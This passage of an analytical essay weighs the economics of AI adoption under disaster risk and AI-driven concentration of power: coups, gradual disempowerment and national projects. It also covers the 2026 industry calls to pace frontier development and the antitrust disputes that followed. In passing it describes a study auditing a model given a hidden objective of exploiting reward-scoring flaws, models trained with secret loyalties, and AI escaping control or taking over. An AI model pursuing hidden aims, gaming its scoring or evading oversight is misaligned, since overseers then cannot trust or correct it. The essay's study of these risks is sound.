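In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman asked how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that might be capable of causing a disaster. They had misuse in mind, but their reasoning applies whatever the cause of the disaster.

The first step is what people learn by waiting. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous, and that if it is, a disaster happens at a rate of 20 per cent a year. Each quiet year is then some evidence of safety. After t quiet years,

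odds that it is dangerous = starting odds × e^(−0.2t).

The chance that the technology is dangerous starts at 20 per cent, which is odds of one to four, or 0.25. It falls to about 8 per cent after five quiet years and about 3 per cent after ten.

Next, society compares the gain in each sector with the damage it should expect there. In this simplified version, a sector should adopt the technology once

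yearly gain > chance that it is dangerous × 0.2 × damage in a disaster.

Let the gain be 1 a year everywhere, and let the damage differ:

| Sector | Damage in a disaster | Expected damage in the first year | Best time to adopt | When firms adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 10 | 0.4 | At once | At once |
| Hospitals | 40 | 1.6 | After about 3 years | At once |
| Electricity grid | 90 | 3.6 | After about 7 years | At once |

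Adoption therefore starts where mistakes would do little damage and spreads as people become more confident. The damage figures are large because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that some sectors cannot return to the old technology after a disaster. If every sector could switch back immediately, there would be much less reason to delay adoption.

The last column assumes that each firm bears only a quarter of the damage it causes. A hospital company then expects to lose 0.4 and gain 1 in the first year, so it adopts at once, although society expects to lose 1.6. An electricity company expects to lose 0.9 and also adopts. This can happen without any manager being malicious or badly informed.

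A tax could make firms wait to adopt the technology, but a single rate would not work well. In the first year, hospital companies ignore 1.2 of expected damage, so a tax of 1.2 would be right for them. The same tax would keep advertisers from using a technology that is worth having. A tax of 0.3 would suit advertisers, but hospital companies would still adopt too early. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a uniform rule helps but generally achieves less than sector-specific rules could, which gives some support to confining AI to particular domains.

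In their model, faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption because it increases the damage a mistake could do. If a technology causes lasting damage of 1 a year, and future losses count for 5 per cent less with each year of delay, the total is 20 in today's terms. If the technology keeps improving and the damage grows with it by 3 per cent a year, the total is 50. A sector's gain from adopting this year instead of next is the same in both cases.

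Extinction fits this model only roughly. In the table, damage stays in the sector that caused it, so advertisers can go ahead while hospitals wait, but a superintelligence that escaped from an advertising company would do damage in other sectors too. Years without a disaster are also reassuring only if a system capable of causing one already exists, so the absence of a catastrophe in 2025 is weak evidence about a far more capable model in 2030.

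Gans's objection that people learn about harms mainly through use applies here too. As Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* explains, he doubts that "lab learning" without deployment could reveal the costs of misinformation, disruption to schools or the replacement of workers. If he is right, a pause would delay both the benefits and the discovery of the harms, so caution would favor faster deployment.

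His answer changes if nobody can undo the adoption. Suppose a technology brings a gain of 1 a year but has a 20 per cent chance of also causing harm of 6 a year, and one year of use reveals whether it is harmful. Society should expect to lose 0.2 in that year. If it can withdraw a harmful technology, it also has an 80 per cent chance of ten more good years, so the expected total is a gain of 7.8. If it can't, it should expect to lose 0.2 every year, or 2.2 over the eleven years, and so shouldn't adopt the technology. Spending the first year on laboratory tests that revealed whether the technology was harmful would bring an expected gain of 8 in either case, because society would then adopt it only if it was harmless.

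Gans accepts that tests before deployment are valuable when adoption is irreversible. Where no such tests exist, he thinks the decision depends on how worried people are. Extinction is irreversible, so his argument for speed has little force against that fear. It is much better suited to the harms that Acemoglu's economics covers, such as lower wages in one industry caused by a tool that employers could stop using.

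The Hugging Face attack falls somewhere in between. It did harm, but it ended, and investigators could learn from the agents' logs. Whether people can learn from the next attack with as little harm may depend on how a company releases its models. A developer can switch off a dangerous model for everyone if it only rents out access, but it cannot take back weights it has published.

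## Common ground with safety advocates on concentrated power

A company that keeps the only copy of a powerful model can switch it off in an emergency, but can also use it against everyone else. In 2025 several safety advocates wrote about dangers like this, in which most people lose power because of AI even if no AI escapes human control. All four mechanisms they describe overlap with the critics' fourth premise.

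### Seizing a state with fewer people

In August 1991, Communist hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Anyone who wants to seize a country needs other people to drive the tanks, guard the ministries and run the television stations, and any of them might refuse.

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer only to the leader. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model that armies and police forces then buy. Or a few people could temporarily have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

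Researchers have tested whether auditors could find something similar to a secret loyalty. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could only question the model from outside as a customer would, failed. Although the hidden aim was to exploit flaws in how developers score answers, not to serve a plotter, the result suggests that an army should not buy a model unless its own experts can inspect how the company trained it.

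This mechanism depends on how far governments automate force. An AI that writes excellent battle plans can't hold a bridge by itself. But a leader already in office needs much less force, and might gain a lot from software that replaces officials who would refuse an illegal order.

### Losing influence without a coup

The second account doesn't require anyone to plan anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems need people to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP. States need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police.

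If AI does more of this work, governments and companies will depend less on people. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to a faster one that doesn't, and governments may fear losing to rival countries in the same way. People could become richer and still lose influence over these decisions. In the worst case, they would eventually struggle to afford land and energy, because AI businesses would outbid them.

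Companies could still find customers if most people became poor, because they can sell to whoever has money, including other AI businesses that want data centres. A government could tax those businesses and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues see a danger in this too. Citizens would depend on the government for their income, and the government would have less need for their cooperation because it would no longer rely on their taxes.

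*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar accounts, which it says assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give institutions time to adapt. The more important difference from Acemoglu is that Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power could pass to AI systems themselves, in which case even the elite would lose control. They also admit that nobody has a plausible plan for preventing this.

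### Losing the reason to invest in people

Some governments neglect their citizens because they get their money from oil rather than from taxing productive workers. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI to have the same effect on all governments and large companies. In one of their examples, a company in 2030 can buy an AI that does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs. The company first stops hiring juniors. As the models improve, it replaces one layer of staff after another without needing to train anybody.

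Oil is a less discouraging comparison than it first appears. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and remains one. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own pasts and found that oil and minerals had not generally made them less democratic, though other political scientists dispute this. But oil never replaced Norway's teachers, nurses or soldiers, and AI that could do their jobs would test the country's institutions much harder.

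Drago and Laine propose protecting the world against AI catastrophes, putting AI in the hands of ordinary people, and strengthening democratic institutions. In the short term, they want developers to build AI that augments people, which is almost exactly what the critics call pro-worker technology. The reasons differ somewhat, since Acemoglu and his colleagues mainly want to make expertise more valuable, while Drago and Laine want powerful institutions to keep needing people.

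### A lead that lasts

The fourth mechanism turns a temporary lead in AI into permanent dominance. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a five-month lead would equal about four years of ordinary progress.

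The United States had a lead of about that size from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. It did not gain lasting control over the Soviet Union, so even a very large lead may not be enough. The leading country must also be willing to use its lead and have enough weapons or factories to do so.

Rivals may also stay only months behind, but the difference in the length of tasks their models can do can keep growing. Cowen mentioned claims that open models are only nine months behind the best ones. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, nine months is two and a half doublings. When the best model can do 27-hour tasks, one nine months behind can do tasks of about five hours.

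MacAskill and Moorhouse want democratic countries to spread data centres and chip production among themselves, and to keep the best AI available to many parties. They also want countries to agree to share power before anyone wins. Three companies that each have a one in three chance of winning might all sign such an agreement, but the winner would have little reason to sign it afterwards.

### What people can refuse to do

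Acemoglu studied a closely related problem long before he wrote about AI. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), he and James Robinson argue that a rich elite gives everyone else the vote because the majority can sometimes threaten to revolt. A promise to share the wealth doesn't satisfy the majority, because the elite can break it once the threat has passed, whereas the vote is harder to take back.

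In a simplified version, a country has an income of 100 a year, of which the elite gets 60 and the people get 40. A revolution would permanently destroy 40 a year and leave the remaining 60 to the people. Revolt is worthwhile if

elite's share of income > share that a revolution would destroy.

Here the people would gain 20 a year from a revolution, but they can organise a revolt only one year in ten. In that year, a frightened elite might hand over everything it has, so that the people get 100. In the nine quiet years that follow, they would get 40 again, for a total of 460 over the decade. A revolution would give them 600, so even the most generous bribe fails. If the people get the vote instead and use it to take 20 a year in taxes, they have 60 every year and no reason to revolt.

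The elite can either concede the vote or use repression. Under democracy it keeps 40 a year. Under repression it keeps 60, minus the cost of enforcement. If the necessary police and soldiers cost 30 a year, the elite is left with only 30, so it concedes the vote. If machines could do the same job for 5 a year, it would keep 55 and would not concede the vote.

If automation also raises the elite's share to 90, the people have more reason to revolt, but democracy would now cost the elite 50 a year, so the elite would be willing to spend much more on repression. If the owners could also disable their machines, destroying 95 of the 100, even a successful revolution would leave the people with 5 instead of the 10 they have now.

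In countries where people already vote, the elite would have to take the vote away. In the theory, the elite similarly weighs the cost of a coup against the taxes it would escape. *AI-enabled coups* is largely about how AI could lower that cost.

The theory has some historical support. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014) that European governments between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. But Ben Ansell and David Samuels, in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), attribute democracy mostly to newly rich groups who feared that rulers would seize their property. If Ansell and Samuels are right, replacing workers with AI would threaten democracy less, and it would matter more whether the AI companies' owners had strong rivals.

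Acemoglu and Robinson's theory and the safety advocates' accounts rest on the same foundation, which is that ordinary people have power because they can refuse to cooperate. The clearest everyday case is a strike. If an employer can bring in a replacement at once,

cost of a strike to the employer = cost of the replacement − wage.

Suppose a port pays a crane operator $60 an hour and loses $500 of business for every hour the crane stands idle. A strike costs the port $440 an hour, since it saves the operator's wage. If software can run the crane for $65 an hour, a strike costs the port only $5 an hour. The operator then loses nearly all bargaining power, even if the port never buys the software and the operator keeps the job.

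So-so automation is therefore enough to weaken workers. This supports the critics, because it gives good reason to think that the power problem doesn't depend on superintelligence. But it also exposes a weakness in one of their remedies, tax changes. These mostly save jobs where a person and a machine cost about the same, and people in those jobs have the least leverage. New tasks would give workers much more leverage for as long as machines can't do them.

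### Myerson's networkers

The economist Roger Myerson, who won a Nobel prize in 2007 for work on the design of institutions, comes close to bringing the two sides together. His paper *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides workers by whether they could work from home during the covid-19 pandemic. "Networkers" could, because they work by receiving and sending information, while "caretakers", who look after local matters, had to go out.

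In his account, motors replaced muscles, but the telegraph and its successors made human brains more useful. Large organisations came to need huge numbers of literate people to process information, and the growth of this middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI could reverse this process, because it can in principle learn any job done entirely through a computer. Large corporations and government departments would then grow while fewer people directed them.

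Like Acemoglu, Myerson starts by asking whether a technology replaces human abilities or makes them more valuable. He shares the safety advocates' worry about global power. His mechanism is gentler than revolt, since it relies on officials who can question a bad order, delay it or tell a newspaper. A ministry with 5,000 officials has hundreds of such people, but one with 50 officials and a great deal of software has very few.

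In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem* (2008), Myerson argued that a ruler needs captains, who will fight only if they trust the ruler to reward them. Successful rulers therefore accept a court or council that could turn on them if they cheat their captains. A ruler whose captains were machines would not need such a council.

He suggests taxing AI to subsidise education, because people have less reason to study if cheap software lowers the reward for intelligence. He also wants to strengthen local political institutions. He calls all current predictions about AI's effects on society "informed speculation", which is fair because nobody has yet observed a country whose government could manage without most of its people.

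### The obedient machine

If one company owned an AI that did exactly what the company intended, and never cheated, misunderstood or went beyond its instructions, alignment in the narrow sense would be solved.

The owner tells it to do the work of the company's 10,000 employees, then to win contracts from every rival, and then to draft laws and choose which politicians to fund. Each instruction might be legal. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it. The obedient AI would simply have analysed the footage. (Employees do not always use their power to restrain the boss. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, its chief executive.)

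Acemoglu's Corporation X is in much the same position, and people in the industry have begun to raise similar concerns. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, listed AI companies as the next danger after authoritarian governments. He pointed out that these companies control the data centres and the models, and could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

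The company still needs electricity, chips and courts that protect its property, so other people could stop it if they acted in time. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would also train AI to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. That would help, but the AI would no longer be perfectly obedient, so protecting people from its owner may mean giving up some of the owner's control. Somebody would also have to decide which orders the AI should refuse, and an AI that refused the wrong ones would be a control problem too.

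In the reverse experiment, everyone has a copy of an equally capable AI, but nobody can reliably control it. No company dominates the market, and no government has a monopoly. If there are ten million copies, and each has an independent one in ten million chance every year of starting an attack that people can't contain, the chance of at least one such attack in a year is about 63 per cent. That chance is the same whether the copies belong to five owners or five million, though five owners would be easier to find and shut down. Even if voters overwhelmingly chose to stop the machines, they could fail.

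The two dangers can also occur together. A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, because they could not easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI had aims of its own, the people who seized power would have made it much easier for the AI to take over.

| | Acemoglu and colleagues | Safety advocates on power | Common ground |
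|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities assumed | AI that replaces some tasks; AGI is distant | From AI that can do most office work to superintelligence | AI can weaken people by replacing them, without being superintelligent |
| Timing | Already happening, over decades | Mostly within years; a coup could be sudden, while disempowerment would be gradual | Institutions have to change while people still have leverage |
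| Who the threat is | Technology leaders, employers and governments | Plotters and whoever leads in AI; for Kulveit and colleagues, also AI systems themselves | A few people who control AI and answer to nobody |
| Remedies | Pro-worker AI, fairer taxes, antitrust enforcement, worker voice | Audits, AI that refuses to help with coups, shared access, tools that augment people | Spread control widely and keep people useful |

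The agreement on spreading control is weaker than it appears in the table. People who fear AI that obeys its owners want more owners, while people who fear AI that no one can control want fewer. Drago and Laine recognize this conflict, and they want to protect the world against AI attacks partly because fear of such attacks leads people to call for central control.

### Licences and a national project

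A government could require a licence before anyone trains or releases a powerful model. Licences tend to favour large companies, because much of the cost is the same for companies of any size. If meeting the conditions costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of annual sales for a company with sales of $50 billion, but half for one with sales of $100 million. Exempting small companies protects start-ups, but not the medium-sized firms most likely to challenge the leaders.

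Europe's privacy law had a similar effect. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers just after the law took effect in 2018. Concentration among the suppliers rose by 17 per cent, because websites tended to drop the small ones. Licensing AI would also let officials refuse licences, and a president could use that power against a company that had criticised the government.

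Drago and Laine note that in 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop AGI. A single national project would end the race between American companies and might guard its secrets better. But it would also give a few people sole access to the strongest AI, which is one of the routes to a coup. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson had already argued in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that this risk made merging the projects a bad idea.

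The original Manhattan Project offers little reassurance about democratic control. Harry Truman had been vice-president for nearly three months, but he learned the details only after he became president. A national project would be safer under close supervision by Congress and the courts, but the secrecy that makes such a project attractive also makes it harder to supervise.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

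In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. A copy of the signatory list (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. These employees have leverage because the companies can't yet do without them. If AI takes over most AI research, a request like this will have much less influence.

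Their statement mentioned "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. A company that stops for six months may only lose its customers to a less careful rival. An agreement among rivals is an obvious solution, but companies that agree to compete less may be forming a cartel.

On 12 September, Amodei called for such cooperation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) summarises the plan as outside evaluators working inside each company, joint action by industry and democratic governments to govern the pace, and coordination with China while export controls on chips continue. He asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Altman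 said the work need not wait for an exemption.

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, replied that the companies were free to slow down on their own. He objected to suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also opposed an approval process and, like Gans, preferred to rely on liability. He told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

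From 9 December 2026, the European Union will treat software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person won't have to prove that the maker was careless. Liability gives officials no power to choose who may compete, but it is weakest against the largest disasters. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $5 trillion of damage, and after human extinction there would be no one left to compensate.

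On 18 September, four paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to slow progress, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but they object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". According to Fortune, they also accept that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

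American courts have been unsympathetic to private agreements made in the name of safety. In 1978 a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. The companies' defence, by contrast, is that four industry leaders who publicly praise the same idea have not necessarily agreed to do anything.

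The law has good reason to be suspicious of agreements between rivals about the direction of technology, which can hurt the public as easily as protect it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. But the lawsuit puts the critics in a difficult position, because antitrust law is one of the remedies they propose, and subscribers are using it to keep the race going.

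Some of Amodei's critics on the left want more regulation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is wrong to say that no regulation is needed but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but finds that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic.

Karpf's best argument is that evaluators will not want to offend AI companies that might later hire them. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors are there because the law requires it. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator in the same office who earns a fifth as much will probably apply for one. He expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain the energy company Enron. A government could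 reduce the problem by taxing AI companies to pay evaluators well and by barring evaluators from working for those companies for a few years.

### Amodei's November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei went further and outlined legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI could be used to build better AI, and control the pace of the most advanced AI development generally. This was a considerable change from the framework in Anthropic's June *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which relied mainly on published risk reports and independent evaluation. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

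*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day. Amodei suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and said the government should perhaps be able to block training or releases. Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to write rules that serve it.

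The charge is plausible because Anthropic already does much of what it wants the law to require of its competitors. But a company that only wanted protection would have little need to suggest that officials could block its own training. It would be fairer to judge the plan by how each rule would affect the leading company's advantage.

The proposed wait is a good example. Suppose companies A and B each make one unit of progress a month, and A is three units ahead. A then builds a model that can double the speed of its research, and B will build an equally good one three months later.

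| Rule | A's lead once both are using such models |
|---|---|
| No wait | 6 units |
| Both wait three months | 6 units, but three months later |
| Only the first company to reach this level waits | 3 units |

Making every company wait equally gives evaluators more time to find problems, but it doesn't stop the leader from pulling further ahead. Making only the leader wait prevents that, though it gives safety inspectors less time with the second company's model. If Anthropic supported a wait only for the leader while it was ahead, it would have a strong answer to Sacks.

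The critics judge a decision by who makes it as well as by what it does. By that standard, a law that Congress passes after public debate is better than an identical agreement between four industry leaders, because voters can remove the lawmakers who wrote it. Amodei himself warned that large technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

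Democrats, whose leaders have called for AI legislation, will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. But Trump rejected the September calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Amodei reports that a White House accord on superintelligence has recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, so Trump's position may have softened since then. If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.
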